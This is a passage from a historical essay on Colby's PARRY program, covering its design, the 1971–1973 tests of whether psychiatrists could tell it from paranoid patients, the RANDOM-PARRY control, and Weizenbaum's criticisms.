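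The exact values matter less than they seem to. Colby and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the numbers somewhat arbitrarily, and that a reply depended on only one or two thresholds. A change in mistrust from 8.71 to 8.21 has no effect on the next reply unless it crosses a threshold. But the numbers do let an offence affect later replies. The program keeps no record of resenting a particular insult, but because anger takes several exchanges to subside, the patient seems to remember it.

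In one of the demonstration interviews, PARRY's fear variable is already high when the interviewer suggests that the patient may be paranoid about the Mafia. PARRY prints "You want to keep me in the hospital." The interviewer says that a mentally ill man should be in hospital, and PARRY prints "I know you are going to try to give me electric shock." The interviewer promises that nobody will do that, but the variables have already passed the level at which the program breaks off, so PARRY prints "Bye" and accepts no more English input.

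### The route to the Mafia

Colby and colleagues gave the program eight "flare" concepts, topics that set off the patient's worries, so that an interviewer couldn't spend an hour on his job and his parents without hearing about the conspiracy. They ranked the concepts by how closely they related to the Mafia. Each concept points to another. In *The Processes of the Model*, the main chain runs from horses to horse racing, bookies, gangsters, rackets and finally the Mafia. Gambling, money, the police and Italians also lead into this chain.

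When the interviewer mentions one of these topics, the program's fear rises in proportion to the topic's rank. If the program recognises a question about the topic, it answers it. Otherwise it prints a prepared remark on the topic. Once it has told its small story about a topic, it prompts the interviewer towards the next one.

One of the demonstrations starts with a question about hobbies, and the patient says he likes films and horse races. When the interviewer asks whether he bets, he replies, "Gambling is bad business." Asked whether he bet with a bookie, he says, "Bookies can't be trusted." The interviewer asks why not, and he says a bookie once failed to pay him. In reply to the next question, he mentions the beating and the friends in the underworld. The interviewer then asks whether the bookie got even with him, and PARRY prints, "No one has any power over gangsters."

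The program had not understood the question. Colby and colleagues explained in their commentary that when it found nothing to answer, it moved one step along the chain, from bookies to gangsters. The reply sounds like a frightened man avoiding the question because the chain and the plot lead in the same direction.

Colby's group conducted the demonstrations themselves and knew which questions would work. The interview that Colby and Hilf printed a year later better shows how a stranger would fare. In that interview, the patient's story got as far as gangsters, but the psychiatrist then asked what else worried him, and the Mafia never came up. The program could introduce a topic that led further into its story, but the interviewer had to follow up on it.

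If the interviewer changes the subject halfway through the Mafia story, PARRY answers the new question but keeps its place in the story. A later prompt such as "Tell me more" can then bring out the next line. In a July 1973 revision of *The Processes of the Model*, the program also scans its own replies and, as Colby put it, "frightens itself". If it has just printed something about a frightening topic, its fear rises a little, though less than if the interviewer had said it.

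### The weak and the strong patient

Whoever ran the program could choose a strong or a weak version of the patient. In the strong version, anger and fear rose faster, and the data included a set of connected beliefs about the Mafia. The weak version had no such beliefs, and its variables started as low as possible and rose slowly. The weak patient was suspicious and dropped hints, but never described a plot against himself.

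Colby and colleagues put the same questions to the weak and strong patients, whose replies are identical at first. Each says that the police brought him to the hospital, that cops arrest the wrong people, and that the law should get "those Italian crooks". Asked whether he is afraid of the underworld, each replies that the Mafia are the worst gangsters. When the interviewer asks whether he is connected with the Mafia, the weak patient changes to a less alarming subject and says, "Racketeers do anything they want", while the strong patient says, "You know, they know me."

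From there the strong patient's beliefs support one another. He believes the Mafia knows him because it spies on him, and that it spies on him to get false evidence. When the interviewer asks what they have against him, the program has no stored answer, so it prints the next belief in the series, "They are out to get me." The interviewer asks what for, and it prints that he has incriminating evidence against the Mafia. When the interviewer asks whether he is sure of all this, the doubt raises the program's fear, anger and mistrust, and it prints "You don't believe me?" It now expects some form of yes. The interviewer types "I am doing my best" instead, and the program returns an empty line to represent silence.

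Even in the more dramatic strong version, the programmers wrote these beliefs and put them in order, and the program doesn't work out any of them. In *A Symbol-Processing Theory of the Paranoid Mode*, Colby proposed that a person might come to hold such beliefs because he blames other people to avoid the unbearable humiliation of blaming himself. But he added that this version of the program contained no procedures for that part of the theory. The program starts with a man who already believes in the plot, and Colby and his colleagues never claimed to explain how he came to believe it. The patient also doesn't develop from one interview to the next, since each starts from the same settings. A psychiatrist who took PARRY for a patient was therefore endorsing only its account of how a paranoid man behaves in an interview, not an explanation of how he became ill.

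### When PARRY understood nothing

A program that matches patterns will often fail to find a match. Colby and Hilf wrote that PARRY could then ask what the interviewer meant, continue with the current topic, or introduce a new one.

PARRY's choice of reply depends partly on its mood. *The Central Processes of the Model* (1974), a later draft of the same chapter, describes the possibilities. If fear is extremely high, the program signs off without a goodbye. If fear is high but not extreme, it answers a question it can't interpret with "Why do you want to know?" or "You pry too much", and a statement it can't interpret with "Who are you really?" If anger is high, it may answer an uninterpreted question with "Perhaps you are just posing as a doctor." Sometimes it prints the next line of the Mafia story. In a calm interview with no story under way, it may just reply "Well, I don't know."

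In another of the 1971 demonstrations, fear and mistrust are high and the patient has declined to discuss the Mafia. The interviewer types "That is OK with me." The program finds nothing significant in these words and prints "That means to me you are in with the others." None of the words is a keyword for DOCTOR either, so it would print an all-purpose reply such as "Please go on" or "I am not sure I understand you fully."

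Both programs have failed in the same way, and either reply would suit many other sentences. But DOCTOR's reply asks the user for more material, while PARRY's makes an accusation, and the interviewer will probably want to know who the others are. He does ask, and PARRY answers, "Telling you wouldn't help any." Unlike DOCTOR's, PARRY's replies after a failure give the interviewer something new to ask about and add to the evidence that the patient is paranoid.

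Colby wrote in *The Central Processes of the Model* that when the program ignores a remark and jumps back to an old preoccupation, the rigidity the interviewer sees is a result of "linguistic non-comprehension and not of the paranoid processes per se". He called it a deficiency that better language handling would remedy. A judge who sees only the conversation can't tell the two causes apart, and a program that understood less would, up to a point, look more rigid.

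The patient's paranoia could not disguise all of the program's failures. Colby and colleagues worried most about questions that mattered to the diagnosis. If the program failed to recognise one and still printed a yes, a no or an evasion, the psychiatrist could draw a false conclusion from a meaningless answer. Other failures were plainly mechanical. *The Processes of the Model* describes a check that made the program print "Bad input; try again" when the input contained illegal characters, which included numbers.

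### Where the two designs differ

PARRY and ELIZA both matched patterns without understanding the person typing, and neither composed its replies from scratch. If anything, ELIZA made more use of its input, since it rebuilt the user's sentence while PARRY mostly printed prewritten ones. The difference between the programs shows in how they respond to the same insult.

DOCTOR responds to "You are delusional" with "What makes you think I am delusional", changing a pronoun and returning the claim to the speaker. PARRY's list of replies to such remarks includes "I think I know what you doctors are up to." This reply comes entirely from stored information about the patient, who is in a hospital and suspects the people who run it, and uses nothing from the input. The stored information also lets PARRY answer when asked his name, whereas DOCTOR prints that it is not interested in names.

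Suppose the interviewer drops the matter and asks how long the patient has been in hospital. In a calm interview, PARRY prints "About a week." After enough provocation, it gives a suspicious reply about why the interviewer is asking. DOCTOR's counter, queue and place in each list also change as it runs, but none of them records whether the user has been kind or rude, so its next reply after an insult is the same as after any other remark that leaves it at the same place in its lists.

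The two programs also differ in what they do when they run out of replies. DOCTOR starts its lists again, whereas PARRY, according to *The Processes of the Model*, removes each reply from its list after printing it. When a list is empty, PARRY prints a request to change the subject, and when it has no more of these requests, it ends the interview. An interviewer who types nothing but the sign for silence will eventually read "I have had enough of this", so the shortage of replies looks like a loss of patience. PARRY can't have removed every reply after use, as it printed "I went to the races" six times in its exchange with DOCTOR.

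PARRY's initiative is its most visible difference from DOCTOR and the easiest to overrate. PARRY could bring up the underworld unprompted, ask the interviewer who he really was, or refuse to go on. DOCTOR's nearest equivalent was to bring back one of the user's earlier remarks. But PARRY's aim of steering the conversation to the Mafia was only a chain of topics that its programmers had arranged, and it could not invent a new route or drop the aim for a better one.

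Not every real patient took the initiative either. Colby and colleagues printed part of a teletype interview between Colby and a 22-year-old man hospitalized with a diagnosis of paranoia. He answered 13 questions, mostly in a few words, and asked none. By contrast, the patient in the interview that Colby and Hilf printed announced almost at once that the Hell's Angels had "a contract out for my death", and soon asked the psychiatrist what he would do in the same position. PARRY's manner lies somewhere between the two. Like PARRY, the quieter man gave specific details. When asked how his enemies had harmed him, he said, "Fighting and one time with a car."

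## Could experts tell PARRY from a patient? The tests of 1971–1973

Between 1971 and 1973, Colby's group ran four experiments, called indistinguishability tests, on whether experts could tell PARRY from paranoid patients. In one, psychiatrists did no better than chance, but they read transcripts of only a few interviews. Later writers usually reduce all four experiments to that result, although the other three complicate it.

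### Rating the patient's paranoia

In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) objected to Turing's game as he had described it. They argued that nobody knows how to recognise a woman over a teletype, and that an ordinary man may have no talent for pretending to be one. They preferred a scheme by the psychologist Robert Abelson, in which judges look for some difference between two people, such as sex or age, and the experimenter replaces one of the two with a program without telling the judges. Suppose that judges comparing a man with a woman pick out the woman 70 per cent of the time. If they pick her out 90 per cent of the time when a program has taken the man's place, the program is too stereotypically male, and the programmer knows what to change.

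Colby's group adapted this by asking judges about a single quality, paranoia. Eight psychiatrists, the interview judges, each questioned PARRY and a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia by teletype, with PARRY first in half the runs. The psychiatrists were local colleagues who had volunteered. Colby's group told them that they would be interviewing hospitalised patients and that the teletype was meant to remove tone of voice and similar cues. The group didn't mention a simulation until both interviews were over, though some psychiatrists "naturally" suspected that the computer was doing more than passing on messages.

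The group didn't tell the judges that a program was involved because a judge who expects one tends to ask questions meant to catch it instead of questions about symptoms. In informal trials with human respondents, the group had also found that when a person joked or played games instead of answering candidly, ordinary judges couldn't tell him from a program with a poor grasp of English. PARRY benefited from the same difficulty, since an evasive patient doesn't answer candidly either.

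After every reply, the psychiatrist rated from 0 to 9 how paranoid the reply was and how paranoid the patient seemed overall. Hilf sat beside him and recorded his reasons on tape. In one interview with the strong version, the psychiatrist asked "How do you mean?" and PARRY printed "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense as an answer. The psychiatrist remarked that his own question "didn't work too well". Three questions later he asked whether the patient had been actively avoiding the underworld, and PARRY told him that no one had any power over gangsters. He called this a non-sequitur, then suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. He kept his overall rating at 9, the score he had given when the underworld first came up.

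The human patients aroused suspicion too. When one of them said that paranoia had brought him to the hospital, his interviewer thought that he might have picked up the word on the ward and that he seemed "somewhat like a put-on".

Sylvia Weber, who had worked on PARRY, read each message from the psychiatrist before the program received it, and retyped any that contained misspellings or characters it could not accept. She never altered PARRY's replies. Colby later wrote that the program was very sensitive to even slight errors of this kind. An illegal character might also have drawn the "Bad input" message and ended the illusion. The patients read the psychiatrists' messages uncorrected. Colby and his colleagues did not think this difference mattered, but it means that they tested PARRY together with a human proofreader. Colby also sat with the patients and typed for anyone who couldn't.

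The eight human interviews also came from only a few patients. Colby and colleagues counted four patients in 1971, one of whom took part four times. In *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter of his book, Colby counted three, one of whom took part six times. By either count, one man supplied at least half of the interviews.

Transcript judges then read the interview judges' typed exchanges. Colby's group wrote to 105 psychiatrists, chosen at random from the American Psychiatric Association's directory, again without mentioning a computer. Each received three transcripts: one of PARRY, one of a paranoid patient with the same interviewer, and one of a patient who was not paranoid. Thirty-three sent back usable ratings. They rated the nonparanoid patient's paranoia as zero almost every time, so they were not seeing paranoia in every transcript.

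The two groups made 41 comparisons between PARRY and a paranoid patient. The judge's final rating was higher for PARRY in 15, higher for the patient in 20, and equal in 6. Excluding ties, judges rated PARRY more paranoid in 15 of 35 comparisons, or 43 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, ran from 27 to 59 per cent. Because this range includes 50 per cent, Colby and colleagues called PARRY a good simulation. The results look different when the two versions of the program are analysed separately.

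| Version of PARRY | PARRY more paranoid | Equal | Patient more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |

The nearly even total combines two lopsided results. Most judges found the strong version more paranoid than the patient (11 to 2) and the weak version less so (18 to 4). If each judge had tossed a coin, a split at least as uneven as the first would turn up about 2 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as the second less than half a per cent of the time. The group ran three interviews with the strong version and five with the weak one, and a different mix would have given a different overall percentage.

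A second measure has the same problem. For each judge, Colby's group put the ratings of all the individual replies, PARRY's and the patient's, into a single order from lowest to highest. They then calculated

Z = (*R* − *n*(*n* + *m* + 1)/2) / √(*nm*(*n* + *m* + 1)/12),

where *R* is the sum of the ranks of PARRY's replies, *n* is the number of those replies and *m* is the number of the patient's. Z is positive when PARRY's replies tend to rank higher and negative when the patient's do. If it made no difference who was replying, Z would average 0 across the judges, with a standard deviation of 1. The average was −0.02, almost exactly as required, but the standard deviation was 1.68, and individual judges ranged from −3.8 to +4.46. Some of that extra spread might come from judges giving similar ratings to a run of replies. Colby and colleagues traced most of it to the contrast between the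 weak and strong versions. Judges were therefore telling PARRY from the patients by degree of paranoia, but in opposite directions for the two versions.

Colby's group considered the contrast a success, and for their purposes it was. They had predicted that the strong version would seem more ill than the weak one, and it did. They also stressed that the program could have failed if psychiatrists had seen no paranoia in it or had rated both versions alike. Instead, psychiatrists who thought they were dealing with a patient accepted PARRY as a paranoid one.

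Before calling PARRY an explanation of paranoia, Colby and colleagues wanted more evidence, such as a treatment that improved the program's behaviour and then worked on patients. They admitted they were still some distance from having any.

### Which one is the computer?

None of these judges had to say which respondent was a machine. Colby called this the machine-question and thought it was of little use for improving a program. In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) wrote that they had asked it "to satisfy the curiosity of colleagues in artificial intelligence".

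Each of the eight psychiatrists had already interviewed both a patient and PARRY. Colby and Hilf mailed the paired transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists, told them that one of the two respondents was a computer model, and asked which one it was. Forty-one replied, 21 correctly and 20 incorrectly.

Psychiatrists might do badly because they knew little about computers, so Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 randomly chosen members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong.

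The two transcripts that Colby and Hilf printed in 1972 show why the choice could be hard. When the psychiatrist tells the human patient, the man who feared the Hell's Angels, that it is nice to have reassuring parents, he replies, "What do you mean by reassuring?" A reader who had heard of ELIZA might well take this for a program picking out a word and repeating it. In the other transcript, the psychiatrist asks what else worries the patient, and PARRY answers, "I thought I told you people get on my nerves." This refers correctly to something said earlier and sounds annoyed, which few readers in 1972 would have expected of a program. Later in his interview, though, the human patient says that he wants "a war with guns and knives" and explains that his doctor won't let him fight on his own terms, which is more specific than anything in PARRY's transcript.

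### The 48 per cent that belonged to someone else

Psychiatrists identified the patient correctly 51 per cent of the time, and computer scientists 48 per cent (32 out of 67). Many accounts of PARRY wrongly give 48 per cent as the psychiatrists' score. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test*, an often-cited survey, attribute it to the psychiatrists who received transcripts by post, while *An ontology-based chatbot for crises management* (2020) attributes it to psychiatrists working by teletype.

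The difference is too small to affect the conclusion, but the error leaves out the computer scientists. Their result is arguably more surprising, because knowing what sort of mistakes programs made did not help them.

A slight majority of the psychiatrists gave the right answer when asked to tell PARRY from real patients, but the totals don't separate those who had noticed something from those who had guessed. The experiment therefore could not measure how many psychiatrists could tell the difference, although *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) states that most could not.

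Later writers also disagree about who was asked to identify the machine. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman include both the eight interviewers and the 33 psychiatrists who rated paranoia from transcripts. *Wallowing in the Quagmire of Language*, an essay on artificial intelligence and psychiatry, also reports that the interviewers were asked afterwards and did no better than random guessing. Colby and Hilf's own 1973 account contradicts this. They wrote that they had neither told the interviewers about the simulation nor asked them to identify the machine. If that account is right, nobody in these experiments questioned PARRY while trying to find out whether it was a program.

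### How much 21 out of 41 can prove

Colby and Hilf gave a confidence interval for the psychiatrists, and anyone can check it. The proportion of right answers, *p*, is 21/41, or 0.512. With *n* replies, the standard error, which measures how far such a proportion would typically vary from one sample to another, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.512 × 0.488/41) = 0.078.

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed proportion, from 35.9 to 66.5 per cent. Psychiatrists in general might have been guessing, or they might have been able to pick out PARRY nearly two times in three. Turing's prediction allowed a successful program to be correctly identified up to 70 per cent of the time. The top of the interval is just below that limit, though the test conditions were much easier than his.

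A sample of 41 is also likely to miss a modest ability to identify PARRY. If psychiatrists could identify it 60 per cent of the time, only about one such experiment in four would produce the 27 or more correct answers needed for the interval to exclude 50 per cent. Adding the computer scientists gives 53 correct answers out of 108 and an interval of about 40 to 59 per cent. A high rate of detection is therefore unlikely for these transcripts, but a small advantage over guessing is still possible.

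In 1973, Colby and Hilf took "some comfort" in their test having found no difference. They cited the psychologist Paul Meehl to argue that statistical tests are somewhat biased towards finding differences. That concern applies mainly to very large samples, in which even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. With 41 replies, the greater risk is missing a real difference.

The interval is also too narrow, because it treats the 41 answers as independent. There were only eight pairs of transcripts, so about five psychiatrists read each pair, if the replies were evenly spread. People reading the same pair see the same revealing line or the same misleading one, and their answers will tend to agree. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample to an effective size,

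*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of judges per pair and ρ is the correlation between their answers. Colby and Hilf reported only totals, so nobody can calculate ρ from their figures. If it were 0.3, the 41 answers would be worth about 18 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 28 to 74 per cent.

Totals can also hide patterns in the answers, which is a more serious problem than a wide margin of error. A score of 50 per cent might mean that every reader was guessing, or that nearly everyone was right about four of the pairs and wrong about the other four. In the second case, readers would be reliably telling the program and the patient apart but mislabelling them half the time. A quiet patient who gives short answers could easily look more mechanical than PARRY. The paranoia ratings had produced a similar effect, with the weak and strong versions cancelling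 each other out.

Colby and Hilf called the 41 psychiatrists who replied a random sample, but only the 100 they wrote to were chosen at random. The other 59 may have been busy, or may have looked at the transcripts and given up. If those who gave up were the ones who couldn't tell PARRY from a patient, the true score would be closer to guessing than the interval allows for. Psychiatrists who found the answer obvious may also have seen no point in replying, and there is no way to find out now why the 59 didn't reply.

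### Reading instead of interviewing

The abstract of the 1972 report states that expert judges "could not correctly distinguish" the program from actual patients. The result means less than the abstract suggests, because Colby and Hilf conceded in the discussion that their 1971 model would fail if expert judges did the interviewing. They attributed this to the model's linguistic and conceptual limitations.

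By 1973, Colby and Hilf were more tentative, writing that judges might "perhaps" succeed if they did the interviewing. They argued against trying this because it would require immense arrangements and many judges, and because a correct identification would not show them what to repair unless they also studied how each judge had made it. These are good reasons if the goal is to improve PARRY, but weaker ones if the goal is to find out whether it could pass for a patient. Colby's group eventually let judges question a later version directly.

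A reader of a transcript cannot repeat a question to check the answer, or ask about something that a man in hospital would know and a program wouldn't. He has only the questions that the interviewer thought of. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's warning against placing "tacit restrictions on the lines of questioning of the judges", which Dennett thought often led people to overestimate existing programs drastically. Colby's group allowed any line of questioning, but the interviewers were trying to diagnose a patient and had no reason to ask questions that might expose a program, which restricted them more effectively than a ban would have.

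### Rating the replies on twelve scales

Colby and Hilf preferred to ask judges to rate replies on several scales, an approach they called the dimension-question. They sent pairs of transcripts to another 400 randomly chosen psychiatrists, divided into three groups. Each group rated the replies on four of twelve qualities, and between 36 and 43 psychiatrists gave usable ratings for each quality. Colby and Hilf did not restate the scale when they published the averages, but their paranoia ratings had run from 0 to 9.

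| Quality | PARRY's average compared with the patients' |
|---|---|
| Mistrust | 2.1 higher |
| Failure to understand | 1.5 higher |
| Thought disorder | 1.5 higher |
| Suspiciousness | 1.5 higher |
| Bizarreness | 1.2 higher |
| Anger | 0.9 higher |
| Delusions | 1.6 lower |
| Fear, ideas of reference, organic brain syndrome, depression, mania | no significant difference |

Thought disorder is disorganised thinking that shows in a person's speech. Ideas of reference are beliefs that chance events or other people's remarks are secretly about oneself. Organic brain syndrome was a term for mental impairment with a physical cause, such as brain damage. The judges did not agree significantly with one another about depression or mania, so the lack of a difference there means little. The result for organic brain syndrome is more encouraging for Colby, because some early interviewers had taken PARRY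 for a brain-damaged patient.

PARRY was angrier, more suspicious and much more mistrustful than the patients, but it expressed fewer delusions, averaging 1.51 against their 3.06. The weak version probably accounts for part of this difference, since it had no delusions to express and appeared in five of the eight original interviews. A human patient could also add new details to his delusion when asked, such as that he had once cut off the gangs' drug supply, whereas PARRY could give only the details its programmers had stored.

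Of all the ratings, those for failure to understand count most against the claim that experts could not tell PARRY from a patient. The patients averaged 0.73 on this scale, and PARRY averaged about three times as much. Psychiatrists reading the transcripts could therefore detect that PARRY followed the conversation less well. Yet other psychiatrists did no better than chance when Colby and Hilf asked them which respondent was the computer.

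These results can both be true. A reader who notices that one respondent keeps missing the point still has to decide whether the respondent is a program or a psychotic patient. Most psychiatrists had seen many psychotic patients and no conversational programs, while the computer scientists had the opposite experience. Critics soon argued that this ambiguity, not the quality of the simulation, explained PARRY's success.

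Colby concluded from the answers to the dimension-question that PARRY's grasp of language needed work. The machine-question had produced a result near 50 per cent, which gave him no idea what to do next. Like the earlier figures, these averages come from many people reading a few interviews, so they are better evidence about those interviews than about how PARRY would do with new questioners.

### PARRY's lines in random order

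For the last experiment, Colby and Hilf built RANDOM-PARRY, a deliberately poor simulation of a patient that printed PARRY's replies at random, whatever the interviewer had said. Two psychiatrists interviewed it. Colby and Hilf paired the transcripts with interviews of real patients and sent them to 200 randomly chosen psychiatrists, asking both the machine-question and the dimension-question.

Sixty-nine people answered the machine question; 34 were right and 35 were wrong. Colby and Hilf gave a confidence interval of 39 to 63 per cent, but that fits the wrong answers. The interval for the right answers is about 37 to 61 per cent. In *Validation*, Colby accepted that when a poor model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak".

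Psychiatrists identified RANDOM-PARRY no more often than PARRY, though it chose its replies without using the parts of the program that Colby had worked hardest on: the search for insults, the rise and fall of fear and anger, and the chain of topics leading to the Mafia. Suitable lines could pass this test even when they were chosen without regard to what the interviewer said. The earlier finding that psychiatrists could not tell PARRY from a patient is therefore weaker evidence that those parts made the program convincing.

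Colby's programmers had written all of PARRY's lines for a suspicious man in a psychiatric hospital, so many of them would fit almost anywhere in an interview. In the interview published in 1972, the psychiatrist asked whether other people at the hospital got on the patient's nerves, and the ordinary PARRY printed "I shouldn't have come here." That sentence could also have answered a question about how he was feeling, why he was upset or whether the doctors were helping him. A psychiatrist would also try to make sense of a poor answer and follow it up, as Garfinkel's volunteers had done.

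Psychiatrists identified the ordinary PARRY 51 per cent of the time and the random version 49 per cent, but RANDOM-PARRY was interviewed only twice. With samples this small, it could really have been as much as 17 percentage points easier to detect. The experiment still shows that a result near 50 per cent is not good evidence that a program has followed the conversation, but it doesn't show that the two versions were equally convincing.

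The ratings did separate RANDOM-PARRY from the patients. It scored about 3.0 points higher than they did for thought disorder and 2.5 points higher for bizarreness, whereas the ordinary PARRY had exceeded its own comparison patients by 1.5 and 1.2 points. Choosing replies by rule instead of at random seems to have removed about half of the excess strangeness. Answers to the machine-question did not show this real improvement at all.

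PARRY did less well on failure to understand. RANDOM-PARRY, which ignored every sentence typed to it, scored 2.3 points above the patients, and the ordinary PARRY, which examined each one, scored 1.5 points above them. Colby and Hilf wrote that PARRY did significantly better than the random version on thought disorder, bizarreness and failure to understand, but in their own table they marked the difference on failure to understand as not significant. Only 25 psychiatrists rated RANDOM-PARRY on this scale, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage.

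The idea that PARRY succeeded because it had something to say makes it easy to confuse having topics with being able to pursue them. RANDOM-PARRY helps to separate the two. It kept the patient's past and his worries, including the racetrack, the police and the gangsters, but could not pursue them. It could mention the underworld but not lead up to it, and it could refuse a question, but not because the question had offended the simulated patient. A judge reading the transcript sees only the refusal and has to supply the reason himself.

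## The dispute of 1972–1976: does a diagnosis excuse bad replies?

RANDOM-PARRY seemed plausible because the psychiatrists reading its transcripts could think of reasons for replies that had none. In September 1972, PARRY talked over a network connection to a DOCTOR program, which could not think of such reasons.

### Two programs and no listener

Cerf's transcript contains 63 lines from PARRY, and DOCTOR responds to every one. At first it reads like a plausible interview that is going badly. DOCTOR prompts for the patient's problems, PARRY prints "People get on my nerves sometimes", and DOCTOR responds that it is not sure it understands. PARRY then prints "You should pay more attention." DOCTOR turns this into "Suppose you should pay more attention", without switching the pronoun, and PARRY responds that DOCTOR is entitled to its own opinion.

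Of DOCTOR's 63 replies, 27 come from a set of five all-purpose sentences, which it uses in almost unbroken rotation. This causes the oddest moment in the transcript. PARRY starts with the racetrack and eventually reaches the centre of its story, printing that he beat up the bookie and thought the man's underworld friends might get even. A psychiatrist would surely want to hear more, but DOCTOR prints "What else would you like to discuss?" because that sentence is next in the rotation.

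PARRY's next line is "What do you know about racketeers?", which looks like an answer to the invitation. A few lines later it asks whether DOCTOR has ever really thought about the Mafia. DOCTOR returns the question with "Suppose" in front of it, and PARRY prints "Let's talk about something else." Anyone who knows the fictional patient's story can see a frightened man approach his secret and lose his nerve. All of that comes from PARRY, while DOCTOR ends almost every turn with a prompt so that PARRY always has something to reply to.

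The two programs exchange no information, though. PARRY asks what DOCTOR knows about bookies and racketeers and what experience it has had of gambling. DOCTOR answers none of these questions, and PARRY's later lines don't reflect the missing answers. PARRY does complain four times, fairly, about being asked the same things repeatedly. But between the third and fourth complaints, PARRY itself prints "I went to the races" for the fifth and sixth times.

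The comments that a human reader inserted in the transcript are some of its best evidence. When DOCTOR asks why the patient doesn't understand its motives, PARRY prints "Shouldn't I be?", and the reader's comment is three question marks. The same canned reply had appeared in the 1971 experiment, where it made just as little sense, but the psychiatrist remarked that his own question hadn't worked too well. He thought he was interviewing a patient, while the commentator knew that both parties were programs and made jokes. Two people's reactions to one sentence don't amount to an experiment, but the difference between them is the effect that PARRY's critics were about to describe.

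Shrager calls the April 2026 reproduction a "quasi-replication", partly because it used Weizenbaum's own ELIZA instead of Cosell's. Its version of PARRY was also about two years newer than the one Cerf recorded. Lars Brinkhoff, who specialises in reviving old operating systems, started it from a copy of the Stanford laboratory's 1974 system, and replaced three missing files with others from late that year. A closer repeat is possible, since Cosell's ELIZA also runs again.

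When the restored PARRY starts, the user can choose a weak, mild or strong patient and can trace the emotion variables, options that the psychiatrists of 1971 never had. With the trace on, an experimenter could see whether fear or anger was high when PARRY refused a question. If both were low, the refusal would more probably be a failure to understand.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum put the critics' case in "Automating psychotherapy", a 1974 letter to *Communications of the ACM*. He argued that some patients communicate very little, so a program that matches such a patient has not achieved much. In the limiting case, a disconnected teletype would perfectly imitate a patient who never answers at all. Psychiatrists comparing the two could only guess which was which, but nobody would conclude that the teletype contained a theory of the man's illness.

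PARRY did reply, so the objection needs a further argument to apply to it. PARRY evaded questions and changed the subject both when its rules called for it and when it had failed to interpret the input. A judge who attributes both to the illness gives the program credit for its failures.

Weizenbaum was well placed to notice this, because he had openly chosen ELIZA's role to excuse the program's limitations. Colby had chosen paranoia because psychiatrists agree about who has it. But an illness that doctors recognise so reliably has conspicuous signs, which a programmer can write into a list of replies.

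The objection came up again in 1981, when a journal published Colby's long account of PARRY with comments from other researchers. The psychologists Izard and Masterson suggested that a paranoid mind might be the easiest to simulate, and the philosopher Joseph Agassi made a similar point.

### The quarrel over computer therapy

Weizenbaum's letter about PARRY was titled "Automating psychotherapy", although PARRY played a patient. He was also thinking of an earlier program of Colby's that played a therapist. In February 1966, a month after Weizenbaum published ELIZA, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, announced a program that they said could "conduct psychotherapeutic dialogue". Meier, who quotes the claim in *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy* (2026), treats the two papers as the start of a decades-long controversy over the moral limits of automated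 therapy.

Colby's reasons were practical. He had worked at a large state mental hospital where, according to 99% Invisible, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes his argument that an artificial therapist patients could use whenever they liked would be better than that, whatever its drawbacks. He and his colleagues thought a computer shared among many users could handle several hundred patients an hour.

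In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum quoted that estimate and asked what a psychiatrist who could make such a proposal thought he was doing when he treated a patient. One of his main arguments in the book was that computers should not be made to do certain tasks. He accepted that people sometimes need psychotherapy but opposed having machines administer it. In a passage quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he wrote that "ultimately a line dividing human and machine intelligence must be drawn". He also asked how people had come to describe machines as human-like and themselves as machine-like.

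Colby did talk about patients in computing terms. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974) distinguished disorders at the "hardware" level of brain pathology from disorders at the program level, meaning strategies that a person has learned. If paranoia was of the second kind, he thought, clinicians might try "re-programming" the patient through language. He meant fairly ordinary therapy. The theory behind PARRY treats paranoid thinking as a way of warding off humiliation, so a behaviour therapist could try to make the patient less sensitive to humiliation, as therapists already did with anxiety. One can accept that suggestion without the vocabulary, and Weizenbaum objected largely to what the vocabulary did to people's idea of themselves.

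The quarrel over whether machines should treat patients made the one about PARRY angrier, but the two are logically separate. PARRY's success or failure at imitating a patient could not show whether a machine ought to treat one.

Both objections bear on Colby's proposal to use PARRY as a practice patient. Medical students could interview it for hours before they saw anyone real, and learn which remarks upset the patient or made him withhold information. Weizenbaum's moral objection has little force here, because nobody needs care. The objection about excused errors has a good deal of force, because a student who mistakes PARRY's failure to recognize a keyword for guardedness learns something false about patients.

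Weizenbaum kept teaching the wider lesson. Kent Pitman took his introductory programming course at MIT in the late 1970s and wrote a more elaborate DOCTOR of his own. In a recollection on the website ELIZAGEN, Pitman says he came to think he had missed the point, which was how easily a tiny program confuses people. He thought more work on the program would only confuse them more effectively.

### Colby's replies

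*Ten Criticisms of PARRY* came out as a Stanford memo in September 1974. By then people had interviewed versions of PARRY thousands of times over the network. In the memo, Colby collected the objections he considered serious and answered them. None of the ten is exactly Weizenbaum's, though several are close, and Colby seems to concede more in his answers than he intended.

One objection was that PARRY is a conjurer's trick, because it answers a few questions well and people assume it could answer all the others. Colby replied that PARRY had to simulate paranoia, the behaviour of a patient, and a person in general. It did reasonably well at the first two, he wrote, and failed at the third because it knew too little. He didn't think that adding "tomes of facts" would help, since facts without better rules for using them can make a program worse.

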